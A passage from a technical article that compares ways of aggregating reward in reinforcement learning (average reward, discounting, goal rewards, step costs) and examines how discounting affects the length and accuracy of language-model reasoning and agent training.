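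Schneckenreither's algorithm estimates the average separately and learns only what remains after subtracting it. On the printer and mail loops, it settled on the right choice after 1 million steps, about a tenth as many as Q-learning needed at γ = 0.99. On a five-by-five grid where almost every move gave a random reward, it earned 5.19 per step, close to the best possible 5.2, while Q-learning earned at most 3.44. Both tests are small, and the second has a steady stream of rewards, which the algorithm was designed for.

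*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the same subtraction in an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. The algorithm performed poorly when the researchers stopped returning the robot to a starting position at regular intervals, and they tested ways to restore its performance. An agent without resets also has to get itself out of bad situations, so replacing the discounted sum doesn't remove every difficulty of unending tasks.

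### Hutter's theorem

Hutter proved a link between averages and discounting that doesn't require γ to approach 1 or the weights to be geometric. The weights can be any positive, non-increasing sequence with a finite sum, and the discounted value at step k is the weighted average of all rewards from step k onward. If this value converges as k grows, and the long-run average of the same rewards also exists, the two limits are equal. The rewards must be bounded, but they need not come from a Markov decision process.

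The weights must not increase from one step to the next. Otherwise, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the weights could be zero on every step with a reward of 1. The discounted value would then always be 0, while the long-run average is 1/2.

Both limits have to exist, and sometimes only one does. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and geometric weights at γ = 0.9, the long-run average is 1/2, but the discounted value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. This happens because the agent's horizon stays the same length, so the next reward always has a noticeable effect on the discounted value.

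Hutter measures the horizon at step k by dividing all the remaining weight by the weight of step k. For geometric weights this is always the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and for weights of 1/(k(k+1)) it is k+1. Hutter proves two results about when one limit guarantees the other:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted limit exists whenever the long-run average does.
- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to k, the long-run average exists whenever the discounted limit does.

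The weights 1/(k(k+1)) meet both conditions, so with them either both limits exist or neither does. Geometric weights meet only the second.

The theorem compares two scores for one sequence of rewards, using the discounted value far into the run, so it doesn't imply that the two rules choose the same policy at the start. Windfall's long-run average is 1.9, and so is its discounted value from the second step onward, as the theorem requires. At γ = 0.99, an agent on its first step still prefers Windfall to Early bonus because of the immediate reward of 100.

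### One definition for sums, averages and discounted sums

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They needed a definition of "sum" that covers all the usual rules, so they let the discount factor vary from one transition to the next. A transition here is one observation and the action that follows it. The score after n steps is

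r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ₋₁rₙ

where each γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the transition at that step. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its expected score is always at least as high.

If γ has the same value below 1 everywhere, the score is the discounted sum. If γ is 0 on the transition that ends an episode, later rewards are not counted, and the score is the sum over the episode. If γ is always 1, the score is the undiscounted sum, which may grow without bound.

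The last case also covers the long-run average. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher gain eventually has a higher running total and stays ahead. If the gains are equal, the same is true of the policy with the higher bias. Early bonus therefore beats Windfall, with a higher total from step 992 onward. However, the definition doesn't capture Blackwell optimality. It ranks Early bonus and Late bonus equally because their totals are equal from the second step onward.

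This undiscounted definition also leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Compare a policy that earns 1 on every step with one that repeats the rewards 2, 0, 0, 2. The second policy's total is higher after step 1, lower after step 3, higher again after step 5, and so on forever. Naik and colleagues' criticism that discounting doesn't rank all policies therefore applies to this definition too.

Bowling and colleagues then ask which preferences a reward of this kind can express. They start from the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility:

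- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change their order.
- For any option between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Their fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that placing the same transition before two histories multiplies the difference in their values by that transition's γ. If γ is 1, for example, an agent that faces two histories with equal probability doesn't care which of them the transition delays. According to the main theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function and some transition-dependent discount reproduce those preferences.

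The per-episode average violates the fifth axiom. In the previous section, an agent could stop or take one more step for a reward of 3. After a first reward of 5, stopping gave the higher average, and after a first reward of 1, continuing did. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it but can't reverse it, so no choice of γ reproduces both preferences. If the state includes the running sum and the number of steps, a designer can still express the per-episode average as a sum by making the reward at each step the change in the agent's average so far.

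## Speed to the goal under each rule

In many tasks the agent should reach a goal as soon as it can. A designer can express this with a goal reward or a step penalty. The agent receives a goal reward once, on arrival, and a step penalty is a fixed negative reward on every step until the episode ends. The table shows the score of an agent that arrives on step T, for a goal reward of 1 and for a step penalty of 1. E[T] is the expected number of steps.

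| Aggregation rule | Goal reward | Step cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | 1 | −T |
| Discounted sum | γ^(T−1) | −(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) |
| Per-episode average | 1/T | −1 |
| Long-run average, task restarts on arrival | 1/E[T] | −1 |
| Long-run average, no restart | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, the undiscounted sum is the same whether it takes 3 steps or 3,000. The discounted sum and the per-episode average both favour speed. At γ = 0.9, every extra step reduces the discounted sum by 10%. The average halves if the agent arrives on step 2 instead of step 1, but falls by only 1% if it arrives on step 101 instead of step 100.

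A reward of −1 per step encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly under either sum but not under either average, because the average is −1 however long the episode lasts.

If the task doesn't restart, the goal reward doesn't affect the long-run average, so an agent scores 0 whether or not it reaches the goal. With a cost of 1 per step, an agent scores −1 if it never arrives and 0 if it does, however long it takes, so it has a reason to reach the goal but no reason to get there quickly.

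### Goal reward and step cost under discounting

The formula for the discounted step cost comes from adding up the weights of the first T steps:

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1−γ^T)/(1−γ)

Let G stand for the discounted goal reward, γ^(T−1). Then γ^T = γG, and the discounted step cost is

−1/(1−γ) + γG/(1−γ)

The first term doesn't depend on T, and the second is G times a positive number, so the two scores rank arrival times in the same order. At γ = 0.9, the discounted step cost is −10 + 9G. An agent that arrives on step 3 scores 0.81 with the goal reward and −2.71 with the step cost. Arriving on step 10 scores 0.39 and −6.51, and never arriving scores 0 and −10.

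The match also holds when the arrival time is random, because the same formula relates the expected scores. If episodes end only at the goal, both rewards lead to the same best policies under discounting.

### When an episode can end in failure

The match depends on the step cost continuing until the agent reaches the goal. The trapdoor from the earlier grid breaks the match because it ends the episode after one step. With a goal reward, entering the trapdoor scores 0, the worst possible score. With a step cost, it scores −1, which at γ = 0.9 is better than the −2.71 for reaching the goal in three steps.

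If the only reward is a discounted goal reward, failing immediately is never better than trying, because any chance of success gives a positive expected score. Adding a penalty for each step can make failing immediately the better choice. Suppose the goal reward is 1, the penalty is 0.01 per step and there is no discounting. An agent with a 10% chance of success after 20 steps expects 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 if it tries, so it does better to enter the trapdoor in one step and score −0.01.

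The designer can restore the match by penalizing a failed agent as if it had kept walking forever. Under discounting, this takes a single extra penalty of γ/(1−γ) on the failing step, which is 9 at γ = 0.9. An agent that fails on step 1 then scores −1 − 9 = −10. An agent that fails on step 5 gets −4.10 from the step rewards and −5.90 from the discounted penalty, so it also scores −10.

Some failures leave the agent stuck without ending the episode, as when a robot slides down a slope that it can't climb. Koenig and Liu studied tasks with such traps in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000). Under the undiscounted sum of step costs, any chance of getting stuck forever makes the expected cost infinite, so the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. Discounting removes this guarantee, whether the task uses step costs or a goal reward. At γ = 0.9 and a cost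 of 1 per step, the total discounted cost of being stuck forever is only 10.

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) gives an example with γ = 0.5. One plan has an even chance of reaching the goal at a cost of 1 and otherwise never reaches it. The other always reaches the goal, at a cost of 3. If the score is γ to the power of the cost, the first plan scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average and the second scores 0.5³ = 0.125, so the agent prefers the first plan even though it fails half the time.

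Koenig's remedy is to remove every state from which the agent can't reach the goal, along with every action that might lead to such a state. The best discounted plan is then certain to reach the goal. The designer has to know which states to remove, and the remedy helps only if some route avoids them.

### Random arrival times

When the arrival time is random, "fast" can mean several things. Suppose an agent can choose between a route that always takes 10 steps and a shortcut that takes 1 or 21 steps with equal probability, which is 11 on average.

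| Score | Sure route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, undiscounted sum | 1 | 1 |
| Goal reward, discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.39 | **0.56** |
| Goal reward, per-episode average | 0.10 | **0.52** |
| Goal reward, long-run average with restarts | **0.100** | 0.091 |
| Step cost, undiscounted sum | **−10** | −11 |
| Step cost, discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | −6.5 | **−5.0** |

The route with the lower mean time scores higher under both the summed step cost and the long-run average with restarts. In 1,000 steps with restarts, the sure route reaches the goal 100 times and the shortcut about 91 times. The shortcut scores higher under the per-episode average because a one-step episode scores 1 and a 21-step episode scores 0.05, for a mean of 0.52.

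Discounting prefers the shortcut because each further step of delay matters less than the one before. Compared with arriving on step 10, arriving on step 1 raises the score by 0.61, while arriving on step 21 lowers it by only 0.27. If the slow outcome took 19 steps, both routes would have a mean of 10 and the shortcut's lead would be

(1 + γ¹⁸)/2 − γ⁹ = (1−γ⁹)²/2

This is positive for every γ below 1, so discounting would always favour the shortcut. With 21 steps the shortcut is slower on average, and the sure route is better when γ is above about 0.98.

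Koenig describes this preference in terms of utility theory, which represents an agent's attitude to risk by applying a function to each outcome before averaging. With a goal reward, the discounted sum applies an exponential function to the total number of steps. This function is convex (its graph curves upwards), so a route of uncertain length has a higher average value than a route of fixed length with the same mean. The discounted goal reward and the summed step cost choose the same route when every route has a known length, but they may choose different routes when lengths are random.

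*Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines path length as the logarithm, to base γ, of the expected value of γ^T, where T is the arrival time. This converts the discounted score back into steps. If the arrival time is certain, the length is the ordinary number of steps. For the shortcut, it is 6.5 steps at γ = 0.9 and 10.5 steps at γ = 0.99. The length approaches the mean arrival time, 11 steps, as γ approaches 1, and the best case, 1 step, as γ approaches 0.

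The same effect appears in Koenig's planning task with five black or white blocks, where the agent must build a stack of three blocks coloured black, white and black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block onto another takes one minute and fails 90% of the time. The plan with the lowest mean time always takes six minutes. When Koenig's results are converted to a discount factor γ per minute, this plan is best for γ above about 0.39. For γ below about 0.01, the best plan takes 21 minutes on average but finishes in three minutes if every move succeeds.

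Few designers would choose such a low γ per minute, but the effect depends on how much the score falls over the range of possible arrival times. If those times differ by thousands of steps, even γ = 0.999 can give a higher expected score to a gamble with a much later mean arrival time.

Economists have found the same property in models of human choice. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) studied lotteries with a set prize and a random payment date. Under the standard discounted utility model, people should prefer a random date to a fixed date with the same mean. In an experiment with real payments, almost all participants made choices that contradicted this. A designer who discounts a goal reward therefore gives the agent a preference for random delays that most people don't share.

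*Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (2024) proves that an agent with geometric discounting also prefers information to arrive at a random time, even though information, unlike a prize, stays useful after it arrives. In *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026), an investor who discounts the time of reaching the goal more heavily may choose riskier investments because they offer a better chance of reaching the goal early.

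A designer who wants the agent to avoid late arrivals can use a score that falls faster and faster with time, such as −2^T. The sure route then scores −1,024 and the shortcut about −1 million. But Koenig points out that if the agent must repeat an action until it works, and the action fails at least half the time, the expected score is minus infinity. This is because the penalty doubles with every attempt, while the probability of needing another attempt falls by half or less. The score therefore can't distinguish an action that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 90% of the time, whereas the summed step cost gives them −2 and −10.

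Speed can also mean arriving before a deadline. The shortcut succeeds half the time whether the deadline is 5 steps or 15, while the sure route always meets the 15-step deadline but never the 5-step one. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) studies how to find strategies that meet a deadline with at least a given probability, such as getting a commuter to work within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 0.99 when there is no strike. The undiscounted sum can represent this goal if the agent receives its reward only when it arrives in time, because the expected score is then the probability of meeting the deadline.

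The discounted score gives some information about deadlines too. *SUN* (2026), which trains agents to seek out new situations, proves that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least

V − γ^(n+1)

where V is the expected value of γ^T, counting 0 if the agent never arrives. Arrivals after step n contribute at most γ^(n+1) to V, so earlier ones must account for the rest. If V is 0.9 at γ = 0.99, the agent arrives within 300 steps with a probability of at least 0.85. But a higher V doesn't always mean a better chance of meeting a particular deadline. At γ = 0.9, V is 0.50 for the shortcut and 0.35 for the sure route, although the sure route is the safer choice for a deadline of 15 steps.

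The undiscounted sum of step costs is the objective that matches the mean time to reach the goal. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) uses this objective and treats it separately from discounted rewards.

### Trading success for speed

Discounting can also favour a policy that fails more often but is quicker when it succeeds. Suppose a careful policy always succeeds in 20 steps, and a hasty one succeeds 80% of the time in 10 steps. With a goal reward of 1, they score γ¹⁹ and 0.8γ⁹ respectively, so the hasty policy scores higher when γ¹⁰ < 0.8, or when γ is below about 0.978.

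In general, an agent will accept a success rate of p instead of certainty to save d steps if γ^d is below p. For example, it will accept a 99% success rate to save 10 steps if γ is below about 0.999, and to save 100 steps if γ is below about 0.9999. To stop the agent from accepting a slightly lower success rate for a large gain in speed, the designer needs a γ very close to 1.

The careful policy earns more undiscounted goal reward, 1 compared with 0.8. If a failed attempt also ends on step 10, the hasty policy scores higher on both averages. With restarts, it succeeds eight times in 100 steps on average, compared with five for the careful policy. The hasty policy is a good choice if failures do no harm and the task repeats, but a poor one if the agent has only one attempt. It also has the better summed step cost, −10 compared with −20, but that sum doesn't depend on whether the agent reaches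 the goal.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, shows what happens as γ approaches 1. It assumes that every episode ends within H steps, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let p be the probability of success and L the mean number of steps in successful episodes. The discounted score is

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + remainder

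where the remainder is at most (H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)²/2 in size. At γ = 0.99, the main term is 0.81 for the careful policy and 0.728 for the hasty one. Their exact scores are 0.826 and 0.731.

As γ approaches 1, the part of the formula that depends on length shrinks to zero, but a difference in p does not. This leads to the paper's main theorem, that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest probability of success and the smallest L among policies with that probability. The theorem also holds when the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies, as with a neural network. If that set is finite, discounting again picks only Blackwell-optimal policies when γ is above some threshold below 1.

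The paper illustrates this with three policies. The first two always succeed, on either step 3 or step 4, but the second finishes on step 4 more often. The third always finishes on step 2 but sometimes fails. The second is never best when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, because the first is equally successful and faster on average. Whether the first beats the third depends on γ. If the first is equally likely to take three or four steps and the third succeeds 90% of the time, the first is better when γ is above about 0.932.

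Ayoub and colleagues also derive a formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough, but it is too close to 1 to use. Even for a task with no randomness and only ten states (counting the same situation at different times as different states), the formula gives a γ within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. In their experiments with language models, they chose γ by trial and error.

The real threshold can also be extremely high if extra steps keep raising the agent's chance of success slightly. Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to solve a problem and can then check its work. Each check takes one step and halves the chance of error, which is 1 with no checks. With a limit of 50 steps, the most successful policy makes 40 checks. At γ = 0.99, the policy with the highest discounted sum makes 6 checks and succeeds 98.4% of the time. At γ = 0.999, it makes 9 and succeeds 99.8% of the time. For the agent to make all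 40, γ must be within about 10⁻¹² of 1. Few designers would want the last 30 checks, so a γ below the threshold can be the better choice.

The theorem covers only the length of successful episodes. Discounting a goal reward gives the agent no reason to cut short an attempt that is bound to fail. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. The first takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second takes 20 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails. At γ = 0.99, the first scores 0.457 and the second 0.413, although the first takes 55 steps on average and the second only 15.

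With a step cost, the steps of failed attempts do lower the score. If the goal reward is 1, the step cost is 0.01 and there is no discounting, the first policy in this example scores 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small step cost as equivalent to discounting in their setting, but in this example a different policy scores higher under each. The equivalence holds near γ = 1 if every policy being compared always succeeds, or if the designer applies the step cost only in successful episodes. Otherwise, the designer has to decide whether time spent on failed attempts matters.

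### Arriving fast and learning fast

Goal rewards and step penalties can have the same best policy but differ greatly in how long the agent takes to learn it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared them on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end and must reach the right. They measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. When the gap is small, a small error in the agent's estimates can make the wrong action look better.

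At γ = 0.95, the action gaps were:

- 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1
- 0.0485 with a step cost of 1
- 0.0509 with both

These figures are easy to derive for the left end of the chain, where the gap is smallest. The goal reward is worth 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 at the start, and a wasted step reduces that by 5%, or 0.0024. With a step cost, a wasted step adds one more cost at the end of the journey, with a weight of 0.0485. With both rewards, the agent loses both amounts.

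Q-learning learned faster with the step cost or the combination than with the goal reward alone, but the size of the gap can't fully explain this. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would give it the same gap as the step cost. If all the agent's estimates start at zero, though, the change would only make them 20 times as large, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves, would behave exactly as before.

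The agent also explores differently under each rule before it first reaches the goal. With a goal reward, every estimate stays at zero until then, so the agent wanders at random. With a penalty for each step, an action's estimate falls below zero once the agent has tried it. Untried actions then look better, so the agent explores systematically.

Suppose a corridor has 20 steps, and at each step the right action moves the agent forward while the wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million actions on average to reach the end, and each step added to the corridor doubles that number. According to Sowerby and colleagues, Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that under a goal reward, learning time in tasks without randomness can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under a step cost, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions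 times the square of the number of states.

*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that changing the agent's initial value estimates can also make learning tractable. A designer can therefore keep the goal reward and start the agent with high estimates, which fall as it tries each action.

A step cost still gives the agent no information about the direction of the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied robot tasks with a reward of −1 per step until the goal. They found that how often the untrained policy reaches the goal is a good early sign of whether learning will succeed. Policies trained with the step cost were better than those trained with more detailed rewards for progress, and could score higher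 even when measured by those detailed rewards.

Rewards for progress can speed up learning, but only if the designer chooses them well. When Sowerby and colleagues gave every third state on their 60-state chain a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than it did without these subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal.

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, trained an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man, where the player must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it. A win gave a reward of 10 and a loss −10. After 1,000 training games, the agent won 0.6% of the time with no reward for pellets, 78.0% with a reward of 1 per pellet and 93.6% with a reward of 10 per pellet. After 2,500 games the win rates were 96.0%, 98.4% and 97.9%, so the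 pellet rewards affected the speed of learning much more than the final result.

The same researchers proved that subgoal rewards can make the agent's route longer. They considered tasks without randomness in which the agent can collect each subgoal reward only once. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the agent still finds the shortest path. If it can choose between routes with different subgoals, the rewards greatly reduce the computation it needs to find a way to the goal, but it may take a longer route. With a discounted reward at the goal alone, it finds the shortest path but needs much more computation.

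## Discounting in the training of language models

Answering a maths question is a goal-reaching task for a language model, in which each token is a step and a right answer earns a goal reward of 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the length of the answer doesn't affect its score. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as common practice in such training. But long answers take more time and computing power, which gives developers a reason to try a lower γ.

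Agents that use tools work in turns. In the usual setup, which *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes, the model takes an action each turn, such as a tool call or a terminal command, and the environment returns an observation. The number of turns is limited, and a program scores the finished run. A designer can discount by turn or by token, and the same γ has very different effects in the two cases. If each turn contains 200 tokens, γ = 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9997 per token.

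Researchers found that discounting per token shortened answers to maths questions with almost no loss of accuracy, but discounting per turn made tool-using agents fail more often.

### Discounting reasoning tokens

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub and colleagues gave each answer the score

γᴷ × correctness reward + formatting reward

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, which the model writes between two tags before it states its answer. They did not discount the formatting reward or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long numbers.

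The models were trained with GRPO. Discounting can make a model collapse, meaning it learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. To slow the change, the training penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which was replaced at intervals. A model that writes short answers also trains on less text, so where this mattered, the number of answers per question was adjusted to even out the total amount of text.

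The theorem in the previous section requires γ to be close enough to 1 but gives no usable value. Ayoub and colleagues first tuned the other settings for the undiscounted model and then tried several discount factors. They chose the one that gave the shortest answers among those that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting.

For GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), each model was trained with three random seeds, and each trained model was evaluated with ten more. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on part of a separate maths collection and tested on four harder sets of problems, with five evaluation seeds. Each pair in the table gives the result without discounting, then with it.

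| Model | Test | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218, then 170 | 91.1, then 91.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 125, then 109 | 80.9, then 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 491, then 385 | 64.8, then 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 328, then 258 | 24.5, then 24.8 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 1,134, then 716 | 51.0, then 61.0 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264, then 800 | 14.0, then 19.3 |
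| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 554, then 318 | 28.5, then 29.9 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 1,060, then 708 | 36.9, then 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 737, then 582 | 50.0, then 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 891, then 700 | 10.0, then 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 522, then 437 | 27.2, then 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 798, then 684 | 35.1, then 34.8 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The gains of about ten points on AMC 2023 amount to only about four more right answers, because the test has 40 questions. The discounted models may also have benefited from generating more answers per question during training.

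Accuracy held up partly because Ayoub and colleagues rejected any value of γ that lowered accuracy in training. When they lowered γ further in an experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, answers kept getting shorter but accuracy fell. A designer would have to repeat the search for a suitable γ for each new model or task.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests one reason for the fall. Take a group of three answers: two right ones, with 150 and 250 reasoning tokens, and a wrong one. Their advantages, leaving out the formatting reward, are:

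| Answer | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 150 tokens | +0.71 | +0.72 | +1.32 |
| Right, 250 tokens | +0.71 | +0.70 | **−0.22** |
| Wrong | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.10 |

At γ = 0.99, the longer right answer has a discounted reward of only 0.08. This is below the group's average of 0.10, so training makes the answer less likely even though it is right. If a model can solve a hard problem only with a long answer, discounting could therefore lower its accuracy by favoring short answers that are right by luck.

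When every answer in a group is right, the size of γ matters much less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if the group contained only the two right answers, their advantages would be +1 and −1 for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. On questions that the model always gets right, a γ of 0.9999 therefore favours short answers as strongly as 0.99 does.

Shortening answers can also make a majority vote over many samples less accurate. Nohara and colleagues varied answer length with explicit penalties, sampled many answers to each question and recorded the most common one. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell as the answers became more scattered. A developer who takes a majority vote may therefore want longer answers than one who samples only once.

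### Discounting turns on AppWorld

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a simulated environment in which agents carry out tasks across several applications. In one of their examples, the agent is asked to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. Automatic checks determine whether the agent has succeeded.

Their method, ProCredit, reruns the checks after every turn. A turn earns half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and a successful run earns another 1 at the end. If a task has three checks, passing one earns 1/6, and a successful run earns 1.5 in total. The training update for each turn has two parts:

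- The run score compares the run's total reward with the totals of other runs at the same task.
- The turn credit is the reward still to come from that turn onward, minus the average over all turns in the group.

Ma and colleagues applied γ only to the turn credit. The table shows what percentage of the 168 test tasks the agents completed, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs. GRPO uses only the final outcome, without discounting.

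| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
| 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 72.8 ± 1.0 |
| 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13 at 35B. The 3-point gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other two are not. At 9B and 35B, the discounted version did worse than GRPO even though it received more information about progress. With the same progress rewards, removing the discount from another algorithm, GiGPO, made no difference at 4B but added 6 points at 9B and 17 at 35B.

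Ma and colleagues blame a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, adding a turn delays all later rewards and so lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5% of the discounted value of those rewards. The reduction is the same whether the agent wastes the extra turn or uses it to look up something it needs.

They illustrate this with two successful runs at a task with three checks. The quick run takes 8 turns and passes the checks on turns 2, 5 and 8. The slow run takes 16 turns and passes them on turns 4, 10 and 16. At γ = 0.95, the reward to come from the first turn of the quick run is

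0.95⁷ + (0.95 + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁷)/6 = 1.11

The first term is the final reward of 1, and the rest comes from the three checks. The same calculation for both runs, before subtracting the group average, gives:

| | Quick run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, γ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Mean over all turns, γ = 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| First turn, γ = 0.95 | **1.11** | 0.79 |
| Mean over all turns, γ = 0.95 | **1.12** | 0.94 |

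Both runs earn 1.5 in total, so their run scores are equal and they differ only in turn credit. With the discount, the average over all 24 turns is 1.00. The quick run's first turn therefore gets a credit of +0.11 and the slow run's gets −0.21, so training favours the quick opening. Without the discount, both first turns get +0.19.

The same effect appeared in real training. With γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest mean credit in 92% to 94% of groups where every run succeeded, depending on the model. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same runs with γ = 1, the share fell to 5% to 16%.

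They sorted the test tasks by how often agents trained with GRPO completed them, to see which tasks the losses occurred on. Each pair gives the result for γ = 1, then γ = 0.95.

| Model | Tasks | Mean turns | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4, then 15.5 | 93.3, then 92.6 |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9, then 20.2 | 73.8, then 69.0 |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7, then 29.3 | 20.2, then 17.9 |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4, then 14.0 | 95.2, then 88.6 |
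| 9B | Medium | 21.5, then 18.0 | 78.7, then 64.8 |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2, then 24.1 | 19.4, then 9.8 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed turns that the harder tasks needed. The 9B model's success fell most on medium tasks in absolute terms, and it fell by half on hard tasks. It also fell by almost 7 points on easy tasks, so the drop wasn't limited to long tasks.

They also tried discounting the turn credit only in groups where every run succeeded. Completion was then 71.7% at 4B, 73.6% at 9B and 74.3% at 35B. Compared with discounting every group, this removed the whole loss at 4B and more than half of it at 9B and 35B. On hard tasks, the 9B model still succeeded only 15.4% of the time, compared with 19.4% without any discount. Since the discounted groups came only from tasks on which every sampled run had succeeded, the habit of using fewer turns seems to have spread to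 tasks that needed more.

### Number guessing and text adventures

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) argue for γ below 1 in *GEM*, which presents their software for training language model agents in a range of environments. To use GRPO over several turns, researchers commonly treat the whole interaction as a single action with a single score. This fixes γ at 1, which removes the incentive to finish quickly, so some researchers tune the limit on the number of turns instead. Liu, Sims and colleagues treat each response as an action and credit it with the discounted reward from that turn onward.

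They tested this on a game in which the model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, needs at most six guesses. Qwen3-1.7B-Base used fewer turns when they trained it with a lower γ, and at γ = 0.9 it learned binary search. In an example at γ = 0.999, it repeated an earlier guess and used all ten attempts.

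The agent has a much stronger incentive to win quickly at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.999. Winning on the fifth guess instead of the tenth raises the discounted value of a reward of 1 from 0.39 to 0.66 at γ = 0.9, but only from 0.991 to 0.996 at γ = 0.999. Even without a discount, binary search gives an agent limited to ten guesses the best chance of winning, so the lower γ may have helped mainly by making a good strategy easier to learn.

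Ma and colleagues cite *GEM* for the claim that γ below 1 is incompatible with multi-turn training that compares groups of runs. *GEM* makes this claim about GRPO, but presents it as a weakness of that method. It sets γ to 0.9 for games and for question answering with a search tool, but to 1 for its other tasks, such as mathematics and code.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that discounting lowered an agent's success rate. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects. The quests could be completed in four commands. With all other settings equal, the agent succeeded in 78% of 100 test games at γ = 1 and in 66% at γ = 0.99.

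With 100 games per setting, a difference of 12 points could be partly chance. Other settings had larger effects. For example, weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version cut success from 78% to 43%. Wang and Ammanabrolu also applied γ to every token, which makes 0.99 a much heavier discount than it appears. Discounting over five tokens at this rate reduces a reward about as much as discounting over one turn at γ = 0.95, and a token written 100 tokens before the reward gets 37% of it.

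*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts by turn, for models that solve maths problems by running code. It reports that choosing the right γ is crucial to successful training.

### Discounting against token penalties

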